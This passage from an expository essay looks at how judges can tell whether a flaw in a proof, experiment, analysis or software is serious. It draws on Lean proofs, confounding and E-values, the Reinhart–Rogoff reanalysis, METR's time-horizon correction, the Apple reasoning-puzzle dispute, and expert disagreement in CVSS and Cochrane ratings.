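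Twelve of the 17 flawed proofs scored at least 5, compared with two of the 13 controls, a likelihood ratio of about 4.6. If 30% of proofs are bad, a score of 5 or more raises the probability that a proof is bad to about 66%, and a lower score reduces it to about 13%. This helps a judge much more than knowing only that the proof has some defect. But with only 30 proofs, the true ratio could easily be half or twice as large.

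The test shows that the grader gives higher scores to proofs in which reviewers found a flaw. It doesn't show that the grader can tell a serious flaw from a repairable one, because the reviewers' verdicts didn't distinguish flaws by how much work they would take to repair. A grader that gave 7 to both Kempe's proof and the flawed version of Euclid's could do well on this test. A better test would use proofs that somebody has since tried to repair, with a record of how much work each attempt took.

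### What a formal proof settles

People can avoid gaps by writing the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean checks every step against fixed logical rules and rejects any proof with a missing step. A complete Lean proof therefore has no gaps for a judge to weigh, even if the judge knows little about the subject.

A judge learns much less from a Lean proof that does not compile, because compilation fails whether the author left out a routine fact or one that is impossible to prove. Authors can, however, mark a missing step with the word "sorry" and have Lean check the rest. If the rest passes, the judge knows that proving the missing step would complete the proof, but not how hard that step is. Wiles made a claim of this kind about his reduction in December 1993, and readers had to take his word for it.

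Lean also checks only the theorem as typed, which may differ from the one the author meant. For instance, subtracting natural numbers in Lean never gives an answer below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. An author who forgets this can prove something easier than intended. The theorem's assumptions may also contradict each other, in which case nothing satisfies them and the theorem is easy to prove.

Yang and colleagues tried to translate the statements of their 398 problems into Lean, without proofs. Each translation had to compile without "sorry" or untrusted assumptions. Two AI reviewers then had to agree that it matched the original when translated back into English and that it was not trivially true. Only 221 translations, or 55.5%, passed. Yang and colleagues call even these provisional, since a statement can compile and still be unfaithful to the original.

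A prominent recent example is OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A Millennium Prize Problem, worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presents an AI-written proof that it can. The company published the proof on 8 September 2026, together with a version in Lean. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof and another model spent 17 hours translating it into Lean. At that point nobody had independently verified the result, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had not accepted it.

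Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but complained that they could learn very little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, said it was "not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field. Huang and colleagues, writing at about the same time, still say AI has only "allegedly" solved the problem.

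There is also disagreement about what OpenAI proved. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Scientific American), Howlett reported that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". Neither complaint concerns a missing step. A judge could accept every line of the Lean proof and still need specialists in fluid equations to explain whether it answers the question they had been asking.

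## When does a confound undermine an experiment?

An extra line of argument may fix a gap in a proof, but nobody can change who took part in a finished experiment. Unless someone reruns the experiment, a judge who learns of a confound has to estimate what the result would have been without it.

### One age difference, three verdicts

Suppose that, in the earlier drug example, 66% of the patients who took the drug recovered, compared with 50% of those who didn't. A critic points out that 70% of the patients who took the drug were young, compared with 50% of the others, and the patients' records confirm this. Each row of the table assumes a different effect of age on recovery.

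| Young patients who recover without the drug | Older patients who recover without the drug | Expected recovery in the drug group if the drug does nothing | Expected recovery in the other group | How much of the 16-point difference age explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 54% | 50% | A quarter |
| 90% | 10% | 66% | 50% | All of it |
| 40% | 60% | 46% | 50% | None, and the drug works better than it seems |

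The critic's fact is true in every row. In the second row it invalidates the study, while in the third the confound has been hiding part of the drug's benefit. The records of who took the drug don't show which row applies.

The judge also needs to know how the researchers dealt with age. If they compared young patients only with other young patients, the age difference between the groups matters much less. If they assigned patients to the drug at random, the age difference arose by chance, and the margin of error already partly accounts for such differences.

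### Fisher and the smoking gene

By the late 1950s, many studies had found that lung cancer was far more common among smokers than non-smokers. But researchers had not assigned anybody to smoke, so the two groups could have differed in other ways. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, suggested that some people's genes might make them more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer.

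Fisher had evidence that genes influence smoking. In his data, about a quarter of identical twin pairs, who share all their genes, had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with about half of fraternal pairs. A judge could accept this evidence and still not know whether the same genes cause lung cancer, or how often.

In 1959, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* that the excess risk among smokers was too large for this kind of explanation. Their argument uses the relative risk, the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other. They considered a relative risk of 9, meaning smokers are nine times as likely as non-smokers to develop lung cancer.

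Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. A proportion p₁ of smokers and a smaller proportion p₀ of non-smokers carry it. If people without the gene have a risk of 1 unit, the average risk is 1 + p₁(k − 1) among smokers and 1 + p₀(k − 1) among non-smokers. Therefore:

relative risk = [1 + p₁(k − 1)] ÷ [1 + p₀(k − 1)]

As k increases, the 1 at the start of each bracket matters less, and the relative risk rises towards p₁ ÷ p₀ but never exceeds it, however dangerous the gene is. To explain a relative risk of 9, the gene would therefore have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

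This condition is hard to meet, because at most one in nine non-smokers can carry the gene, even if every smoker does. The gene would also have to increase the risk of cancer by a factor of at least nine, because the relative risk can't exceed that factor even if every smoker carries the gene and no non-smoker does. For example, if half of smokers and a tenth of non-smokers carried a gene that multiplies the risk by 20, the relative risk would be only 3.6.

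A judge with some school algebra can check all of this, but the algebra doesn't rule out a gene that meets the conditions. To rule one out, the judge has to rely on people who know what else affects lung cancer. Cornfield and colleagues added that nobody had found or even suggested a strong enough confound.

Fisher was partly right about the genes. In 2008, three research groups reported variants on chromosome 15 that are linked to both smoking and lung cancer. Each copy is associated with roughly 30% higher odds of the disease, so even two copies do not double the odds. The confound exists, but it is much too weak to explain a ninefold risk.

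### How strong would the confound have to be?

Cornfield's calculation assumes that people either have the confound or don't. Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a more general limit that also covers confounds with many levels, or several confounds together. It uses two numbers. One, here called a, is how many times more common the confound is in one group than in the other. The other, b, is how many times it multiplies the risk of the outcome. The most that the confound can inflate the relative risk is a factor of:

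B = (a × b) ÷ (a + b − 1)

*Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) applies this to a study of infant deaths. Infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as infants fed only breast milk. The researchers had adjusted for family income, the mother's education and several other factors, but not for smoking. If smoking were twice as common among mothers who do not breastfeed, and multiplied the risk of these deaths by four, B would be 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6. Dividing 3.9 by 1.6 leaves a relative risk of at least 2.4, so smoking could explain only part of the association under these assumptions.

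A judge may not have figures for a and b. VanderWeele and Ding therefore propose the E-value, which is how large a and b would both have to be to explain the whole association. Setting a and b equal to E, and B equal to the relative risk RR, gives E² ÷ (2E − 1) = RR. The solution is:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The table gives the E-value for three relative risks, and what would remain of each after allowing for the smoking confound above.

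| Relative risk | E-value | Lowest relative risk that could remain if B is 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 17.5 | 5.6 |
| 3.9 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

A confound that could reverse a relative risk of 1.3 would leave most of a ninefold relative risk unexplained. A judge who knows only that the researchers forgot to adjust for smoking can't tell which case applies.

The 17.5 in the first row is compatible with Cornfield's figure of nine. A confound exactly nine times as common among smokers could explain a relative risk of 9 only if its effect on cancer were unlimited. If its association with smoking and its effect on cancer are equally strong, both have to be 17.5.

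A layperson can calculate the E-value with a calculator and the relative risk, which a study normally reports. A cautious judge would repeat the calculation with the end of the confidence interval closer to 1. In the infant study that end is 1.8, which gives an E-value of 3.0 instead of 7.3.

Deciding whether a confound of that strength is plausible still takes expertise. VanderWeele and Ding leave this to readers, but offer a rough guide that factors which double or triple a risk are not particularly common in biomedical and social research. They also suggest calculating how the result would change if one of the measured factors were left out. If leaving out income would change the result only slightly, an unknown confound would have to matter much more than income to overturn it.

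How reassuring an E-value is also depends on which factors the researchers adjusted for. An E-value of 2.5 is more reassuring in a study that has already adjusted for income, education, occupation, home ownership and wealth than in one that recorded only whether each mother went to college. In the first study, a confound would need a strength of 2.5 beyond what those five factors capture to explain away the result. A judge has to know the subject to say which confounds remain, and even trained raters may disagree about how much bias is likely.

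An E-value measures only how robust a result is to confounding. A result can have a high E-value and still be wrong because researchers measured the outcome badly or published only their most striking result. A low E-value doesn't show that the effect is absent, because small effects always have low E-values, however carefully researchers measure them.

Nearly every study reports a p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if there were no association. A small p-value is evidence of an association but doesn't show what caused it, so it can't replace the E-value. VanderWeele and Ding compare two findings about breastfeeding. Its association with less childhood leukaemia had a p-value below 0.001 but an E-value of only 1.8. Its association with less ovarian cancer among mothers had a weaker p-value, 0.006, but a higher E-value, 3.4. The evidence of an association was stronger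 for leukaemia, but the association with ovarian cancer would be harder to explain by a confound.

### A spreadsheet slip and a bad year in New Zealand

When a flaw is in the analysis rather than the choice of groups, anyone with the data can correct it, rerun the analysis and see how much the result changes. A well-known dispute in economics shows that even the most obvious mistake can matter little.

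In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published figures on growth in 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009. In years when a country's public debt was above 90% of its GDP, growth averaged −0.1%. At lower levels of debt it averaged about 3% or 4%. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the research to argue for cutting public debt.

In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) could not reproduce these results from the data Reinhart and Rogoff had put online. They asked for the working spreadsheet, received it, and found three main problems.

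The easiest flaw to confirm was a slip in a formula, which averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49 and so left out five countries. Reinhart and Rogoff also excluded the first few post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when all three had high debt. They kept the same years for the United States, whose economy shrank in three of the four. Finally, they gave every country equal weight, however many years its debt had been above 90% of GDP. Britain's 19 years, with average growth of 2.4%, counted the same as New Zealand's one remaining year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%.

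Herndon and colleagues recalculated average growth above the 90% level with every combination of these problems.

| Problems left in the analysis | Average growth |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet slip | 1.9% |
| Excluded years | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country | 1.9% |
| Slip and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Slip and equal weights | 1.4% |
| Excluded years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |

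(An error in copying New Zealand's figure accounts for the remaining 0.1 points.)

Each problem lowers the average by 0.3 points on its own, but the excluded years and equal weights together lower it by 1.9. New Zealand is the main reason. Its economy grew by an average of 2.6% over its five years of high debt, so including all five does little to lower the average. Excluding the first four leaves only 1951, a terrible year, and equal weighting then gives that single year an eighth of the total weight.

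Correcting only the spreadsheet formula in Reinhart and Rogoff's study would have raised average growth for countries with debt above 90% of GDP from about 0.0% to 0.3%, so the apparent collapse in growth above that threshold would have remained. Yet the formula error is the one problem that someone with no training in economics can confirm by clicking on a cell, and Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged it. A judge who took it as proof that the study was worthless would have been right to doubt the result, but the error didn't justify that doubt.

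The weighting is harder to judge. Reinhart and Rogoff defended their method, and Herndon and colleagues concede that there is a case against simply counting years. Nineteen consecutive years in one country are not 19 independent pieces of evidence, because conditions in one year tend to carry over into the next. A fair weight for Britain may therefore be less than 19 times New Zealand's, though it is hard to see why the two should be equal. Pollin was still answering critics of the reanalysis the next year, in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication* (2014).

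The corrected figures still show a difference that needs explaining. Growth averaged 3.2% when debt was between 60% and 90% of GDP, and 2.2% when it was higher. An economy growing at 3.2% a year would be about a fifth larger after two decades than one growing at 2.2%, so a finance minister might consider the difference large, although Herndon and colleagues say it isn't dramatic.

The figures also don't show that debt slows growth. A recession reduces tax revenue and increases spending on benefits, so slow growth can also cause debt. Herndon and colleagues knew this, but in their replication they followed Reinhart and Rogoff in assuming that debt was the cause. Rerunning the spreadsheet measured the errors in the averages, but it couldn't measure how much of the association came from slow growth increasing debt, which matters more to somebody deciding whether to cut public spending.

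### A correction to AI time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates models' "time horizons". A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths.

In March, METR (2026) described a mistake it had recently fixed in how it regularized these curves. Regularization discourages a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less.

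The 20% would have been very hard to guess from a description of the mistake. A non-expert told that a central calculation was wrong might have thrown out all the estimates, while a statistician might have expected a change too small to notice. METR got the figure by rerunning the analysis, and others can do the same because its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page links to the code and raw data.

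Whether 20% is a lot depends on what someone uses the estimates for. In January 2026, an earlier post from METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had grown about sixfold over the previous nine months. If the correction lowered the latest estimate by 20% and left the earlier one unchanged, the increase would still be almost fivefold. At the sixfold rate, growth would offset a 20% reduction in about five weeks. The mistake therefore barely affects the claim that time horizons are growing quickly. It would matter more to a company that had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above ten hours, because a model measured at eleven hours might really have a horizon of just under nine.

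The rerun measured only the effect of the mistake METR had found. The March post also discusses other reasonable ways to model the same data, and treats the need for more tasks as a separate source of uncertainty. The January post, written by one of the original research's main authors, warns that many people overstate how precise the estimates are. A better curve can't show how a model would perform on kinds of task METR has never given it.

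### Puzzles with no solution

Researchers can also rerun an experiment and still disagree about what a flaw implied. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle that could be made gradually harder. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the models' accuracy fell to almost zero, and the researchers concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalizes.

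In one of the puzzles, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held three people in the larger versions. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, pointed out that these versions have no solution with six or more pairs. The Apple team had counted the models' answers to the impossible versions as failures.

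A judge can confirm this for six pairs without following the mathematics, because a short program can try every position the travellers can reach. The revised Apple paper covers only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. But Shojaee and colleagues maintain that their main findings stand, since the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. On this view, the impossible puzzles affected only a part of the graph where accuracy was already close to zero.

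Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the test with only solvable puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved versions with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, a version with very few valid solutions. This is good evidence that a larger puzzle isn't necessarily harder. It is weaker evidence about the original results, because the researchers also used a model that Apple had not tested and, for the largest puzzles, a bigger boat.

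Lawsen's other main objection was about length. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. Lawsen estimates that a model needs about ten tokens (fragments of text) per move, so fifteen disks would take about 330,000 tokens, far above the 64,000-token limit in Apple's tests. But eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens, and models were already failing with about that many disks. According to Shojaee and colleagues, the first wrong move with eight disks typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, and their model still failed consistently from about eight disks.

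When Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials to be sure. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they were testing whether models can carry out the steps themselves, and that giving models the algorithm had not helped. Which results matter more depends on whether "reasoning" means finding a method or following one without mistakes, and another experiment can't settle that. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may be partly philosophical.

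Lawsen's comment had a flaw too. An earlier version assumed that models write out the full list of moves again at every step, so the token limit would stop them at six or seven disks, which fitted Apple's results well. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and the corrected calculation puts the limit at 12 or 13. Lawsen wrote that his high-level conclusion was unchanged, much as the Apple team had done after dropping the impossible puzzles. But the corrected limit no longer matched the point where models failed, so he had to argue that the models were choosing to stop early.

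## Do experts agree on how serious a flaw is?

Developers train and test AI critics using severity ratings from experts as the reference answers. Shao and colleagues rewarded their proof verifier for matching mathematicians' scores, and Jin compared AI reviewers' "decisive" concerns with those of area chairs. Both methods assume that another expert would have given much the same answer. If experts disagree, a critic can lose marks for a correct rating, and training can teach it one expert's mistakes.

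### The same weakness, scored twice

Security professionals have an official scale, CVSS, and a manual for it, so they ought to agree more than most experts. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four weaknesses each. Everyone in a group read the same descriptions, which most found clear, and most said they often rate similar weaknesses. They could therefore take each weakness as given and judge only how serious it was.

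One flaw was stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page and it runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page. A CVSS score depends partly on whether anyone besides the attacker has to do something. In the official examples, the answer is yes because the victim has to visit the page, and 58% of participants agreed. The argument for "no" is that the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to do anything unusual.

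CVSS scorers must also judge whether the damage spreads beyond the faulty component. About 60% of participants said no and 40% said yes. For a typical attack of this kind, which needs no privileges and does limited damage to secrecy and data, those two answers can move the score from 5.4 ("medium") to 7.2 ("high").

Participants split in about the same proportions on the second question for all five weaknesses that Wunder and colleagues analysed, although the correct answer was "yes" for two and "no" for three. You could therefore learn almost nothing about a weakness from a participant's answer. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

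Participants also disagreed with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of them rescored two of the weaknesses they had originally scored, and 68% of this group put at least one at a different severity level. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed level, 27 up and 24 down. This near-even split suggests that the participants had not all become stricter or all become more lenient.

Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how many questions people answered correctly, although Wunder and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experience did help. Their results probably understate the disagreement in everyday scoring, because they concentrated on three questions whose answers depend little on how people use the software and left out the questions about damage, whose answers depend heavily on it.

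### Trials, web pages and conference papers

Medical researchers who combine the results of many trials first rate each trial's risk of bias. Cochrane, which publishes such reviews, has a standard tool for this. Some of its questions are nearly factual, such as how the trial's researchers produced the random sequence for assigning patients to treatments. Others require a judgment about consequences, such as whether missing results could have distorted the findings.

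*Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared Cochrane reviewers' ratings of 108 physical therapy trials with those of an outside panel. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.62 for the random sequence but 0.02 for the overall risk of bias, barely better than chance. The largest group of disagreements was 45 trials that Cochrane's reviewers rated "high" risk and the panel rated "unclear". The two groups may have seen the same gap in a report and differed over whether to assume the worst.

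Other comparisons found better agreement but a similar pattern. *Applying the Risk of Bias Tool in a Systematic Review* covered asthma trials and found a kappa of 0.86 for the random sequence, 0.44 for missing data and 0.41 for the overall risk. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* looked at 74 trials that two different reviews had rated, and found a kappa of 0.69 for the random sequence and 0.37 for missing data. Missing data is the closest match to an undisputed flaw, since both sets of reviewers could read how many patients had dropped out.

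That last comparison also found fairly good agreement on a summary score, with a coefficient of 0.71, so agreement on overall ratings isn't always poor. Kappa can also exaggerate disagreement. *Effectiveness of booster strategies to promote physical activity maintenance*, a review that used a newer version of the tool, reports a kappa of only 0.35 but notes that most of its ratings fell into the same category, which lowers kappa even when raters often agree.

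Designers of websites and software call disagreement among evaluators the evaluator effect. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators watched the same recordings of people using a program. Between them they found 93 problems, of which only 20% were found by all four. Each evaluator then picked the ten most severe problems from the full list, which included problems they had missed themselves. No problem was in all four top tens, though pairs of evaluators may still have overlapped a good deal.

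A larger experiment in peer review tested agreement on whole papers rather than on individual flaws. In 2021 the organizers of NeurIPS sent a random 10% of submissions to two separate committees without telling either committee. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the conference accepted 92 papers that it would otherwise have rejected. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that up to 23% of decisions may depend on who reviews the paper.

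A 23% disagreement rate is high for a conference that accepts only about a quarter of papers. If each committee accepts 25% of papers and they disagree about 23%, each accepts 11.5% that the other rejects, which is nearly half of the papers it accepts. Some of this disagreement must come from committees noticing different flaws or valuing a paper's strengths differently, so the experiment can't show how much they disagree about the severity of a known flaw.

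McAleese and colleagues had a similar problem with contractors rating CriticGPT. Two contractors comparing the same pair of critiques often disagreed about which was better overall, especially for ordinary ChatGPT programs that had received low ratings. They agreed significantly more often when the program contained a planted bug and the form described it. The description gave both contractors the same main thing to look for. But planted bugs were also more severe on average than the ChatGPT bugs people had caught in ordinary reviews, which may have made some choices easier.

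The disagreement probably affected training. Critics that learned only from comparisons of unmodified programs did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect that inconsistent ratings produced a poor reward model, the system that predicts human ratings and guides the critic's training.

### The highest score a perfect critic can get

Suppose two experts label each flaw as serious or not serious, and each is right with probability p. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. They are also symmetric, so an expert is as likely to call a serious flaw minor as the reverse. The experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

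agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If the experts are right more often than not, solving for p gives:

p = [1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)] ÷ 2

If they agree 74% of the time, p is about 0.85. A perfect critic tested against one of these experts would match the expert's label only when the expert was right, so it would appear to be about 85% accurate.

Labels like these also make critics look more alike than they are. A critic that is really right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the expert's, would score about 78%. Its true ten-point gap from a perfect critic would shrink to about seven points, so researchers would need a larger test to detect it.

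A score well above the ceiling is a bad sign. A critic that matched this expert's labels 95% of the time would have to repeat many of the expert's mistakes, and its true accuracy could not be much above 90%.

Researchers therefore need to know how well experts agree with each other before they blame a critic for disagreeing with the experts. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues don't give a figure for how well their senior researchers agreed with each other on severity, so the low kappa between those researchers and Gemini may partly reflect how hard severity is to judge.

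### When experts make the same mistake

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that experts' errors are independent. Experts read the same textbooks and remember the same disasters, so they tend to misjudge the same flaws.

Suppose a fifth of flaws look more serious than they are, as the overflow in curl did to whoever scored it 9.8. Each expert labels 10% of these flaws correctly and 95% of the others, and the experts' errors are independent within each group. They will agree about 89% of the time. From that agreement rate, the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 94%, but each expert is right only 78% of the time.

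| | True accuracy | Score against one expert |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect critic | 100% | 78% |
| A critic that gets every misleading flaw wrong and every other flaw right | 80% | 94% |

Training on these labels would favour the worse critic. A majority vote of three experts would not help, because it would mislabel 97% of the misleading flaws, compared with 90% for one expert. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce new biases into human ratings, and that consistent biases could make training worse.

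In the CVSS study, about 60% of participants wrongly judged whether the damage spreads for each of the two cross-site scripting flaws. If 11 such people voted, the majority would be wrong about 75% of the time, and a very large panel would almost always be wrong. Researchers could detect this only because CVSS has an official answer. For a confound or a gap in a proof, there may be nothing to compare the vote with.

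### How *FindTheFlaws* gets its labels

In three of the five datasets in Recchia and colleagues' *FindTheFlaws*, most of the known errors were added deliberately. GPT-4 inserted errors into worked solutions to 95 theorem-based problems, and the researchers reviewed each one. It also added bugs to programs, and the researchers kept a bug only if the program then failed a test. For graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions, and 20 experts, 17 of whom had PhDs, checked the drafts and rewrote most of them to make the errors harder to spot.

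Two clinicians answered each of 319 medical exam questions and explained what was wrong with GPT-4's answer. They reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer, and Recchia and colleagues marked those questions as unreliable. They suggest that some of these disagreements may reflect differences between British and American medical practice.

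The fifth dataset covers law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language with a formal grammar. Experts read 452 AI-written arguments and flagged every sentence they found illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously wrong. In surgery and Lojban, a sentence counts as "flawed" if both reviewers flagged it and "ambiguous" if only one did. In law, which had three reviewers, two had to flag a sentence for it to count as flawed. Recchia and colleagues leave ambiguous sentences out when they score AI models.

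The two surgery reviewers disagreed about 479 of 2,383 sentences, or 20%. Under the assumptions of the earlier formula, a perfect critic would score 89% against one of them. Leaving out the sentences they disagreed about raises this to about 98%, because both reviewers would rarely make the same mistake by chance. But those are probably the sentences on which a judge most needs help.

In these labels, reviewers recorded what was wrong and often where, but not how much it mattered. In four of the 95 theorem-based solutions, the planted error left the final answer correct. The labels can show whether a critic found a real error, but someone would have to rate the severity of each error to test whether the critic's severity ratings are well calibrated.

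One dispute about Lojban does concern how serious a flaw is. One reviewer objected to 18 questions because the supposedly correct sentence broke a sentence-construction rule. The other replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking this kind of rule makes a sentence ungrammatical. Neither seems to have doubted that the sentences broke the rule.

### Four reasons for disagreement

Random error is the easiest to reduce. A rater may be tired, misread a description or hesitate between two levels and pick one. The CVSS users changed their minds in both directions after nine months, which suggests that random error is common. Combining several experts' ratings reduces it well. If each expert is independently right 85% of the time, a majority of three is right about 94% of the time and a majority of five about 97%.

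Adding raters costs more money, and the raters have to work separately. If they talk to each other, they may agree because the first one to speak was confident. The CVSS users in the survey reported that an average of ten people take part in an assessment, but they also said they usually consult a coworker when they are unsure.

Experts may also agree about the facts and the purpose of the work but differ in how much they require before calling a flaw serious, as the Lojban reviewers did. Adding raters would only produce a compromise between their standards, which would change with the choice of raters. An explicit scale is a better remedy, provided people use it as written. Only 38% of CVSS users knew that "availability" refers to the service and not to its data, and about 30% had never read the manual. Those who consulted it while scoring did about 0.4 standard deviations better, but this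 doesn't prove that reading it helps, because careful people may be more likely to open a manual.

Training may help raters agree when they use a scale. *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, a plan for a study of Cochrane's tool, describes a team whose ratings agreed more closely than those in earlier research. The team suspected that its specific decision rules and intensive training were the reason, and proposed to test this.

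Asking which of two flaws is worse can also help, since two people with different thresholds may still rank the flaws in the same order. McAleese and colleagues used comparisons because people's ratings are more consistent within a comparison than across separate tasks. But a ranking doesn't show whether the worse flaw is bad enough to reject the work. A scale can also be wrong even when people use it consistently, as Heartbleed's "medium" rating showed.

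Experts sometimes disagree because they imagine different uses for the same work. For the file-access function, one may picture a public server and another a student's laptop. Participants in the CVSS study left 67 comments saying they lacked the context to rate the damage, compared with nine about whether it spreads. An experienced user in the researchers' smaller preliminary survey wrote that it was "unclear which exact data gets endangered".

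Stating the purpose before anyone rates the flaw should remove much of this disagreement. CVSS has optional scores for adapting a rating to a particular setting, but only 55% of participants used any of them at work. A label made for one purpose applies only to that purpose, so a developer who trains a general-purpose critic would need labels for several uses and would have to tell the critic which use applies.

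The remaining disagreements are about questions that nobody has answered yet, as when Fisher suggested in the late 1950s that a gene might predispose people to both smoking and lung cancer. Averaging expert opinions cannot resolve them. If 70% of experts call a confound harmless, it may still be serious, and polling a thousand more would only give a more precise estimate of the share who think so.

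Labels based on later outcomes can settle some of these questions. Geneticists eventually measured how strongly the suspected genes affect lung cancer, and Wiles's repair showed what it took to fix the gap in his proof. For software, researchers can check whether attackers later used a weakness.

Outcomes take time to appear, though, and the original rating can change them. If a "critical" rating leads everyone to install a fix within a week, attackers may never use the flaw, and the record will make it look harmless. Flaws that people ignored will be overrepresented among those that caused damage. Researchers would have to correct for this by comparing flaws that people fixed equally quickly, or by testing exploits against the unfixed version.

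Until there is an outcome, the most accurate label records the experts' disagreement. Most training and testing methods instead require a single answer. If someone had asked a mathematician in December 1993 whether fixing the gap in Wiles's proof would take a new idea, the mathematician would have had to guess. A critic trained on that guess would have learned to sound certain about something nobody yet knew.

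## Can the significance of a flaw be made checkable?

One false clause settled the logic puzzle because the rules defined what a false clause meant. For most other work, the judge needs a second certificate showing whether the flaw matters. Who could supply it depends on the kind of flaw.

| Flaw | Certificate that it matters | Certificate that it doesn't matter | What the judge still has to decide |
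|---|---|---|---|
| Security weakness | The critic can give a working exploit | Nobody has a comparably short one | Whether the test conditions resemble real use |
| Gap in a proof | The critic can give a counterexample, but only if the theorem is false | The author can write out the repair | What to make of a gap that nobody has repaired in a theorem that nobody has refuted |
| Confound | Either side can give a reanalysis or new data in which the result disappears | Either side can give a bound on the confound's effect, or new data in which the result survives | Whether a confound of the necessary strength is plausible |

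An exploit can be short because it has to work only once, but showing that a weakness is harmless means ruling out every possible attack, including attacks that combine it with undiscovered bugs. Stenberg's argument that curl's overflow was harmless depended on who normally chooses the retry delay. To check that, someone would have to look at every program that uses curl, and nobody can list them all.

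A narrower claim that a flaw is harmless can sometimes be checked. For example, a list of the folders on one machine can show that GPT-4's loose test on folder names exposes nothing there. That result holds only for that machine, and only until somebody adds a folder.

The author of a flawed proof needs only one working repair to show that the flaw can be fixed. For a critic who wants to show that no repair is possible, the only short way is to give a counterexample to the theorem. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers of positive whole numbers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone with a calculator can check that both sides equal 61,917,364,224. A judge who has done so knows that any supposed proof of the conjecture contains a fatal gap, even without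 knowing where it is.

A true theorem has no counterexamples, even if its proof is bad, as Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was. Counterexamples also cannot refute a claim that something exists. To refute OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result that some smooth flow breaks down, a critic would have to show that no smooth flow ever does.

When the flaw is a confound, both sides can use the same kinds of evidence. Even with a bound, someone still has to decide which confounds are plausible. A new randomized experiment avoids that question because random assignment breaks the link between the treatment and any confound, including ones nobody has thought of.

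### What "fatal" adds to "flawed"

A critic who says that a proof has a flaw is making a claim of this form:

there is a step in the proof that is wrong

A critic who says that the flaw is fatal is making a much larger claim:

there is a step in the proof that is wrong, and every acceptable repair fails

To call a flaw fatal is to claim that no acceptable repair works. Failed repairs cannot prove this unless the possible repairs are few enough to check them all, whereas one acceptable repair that works can disprove it. For a security weakness, the serious claim is that some attack works, so a single working attack can serve as the critic's certificate.

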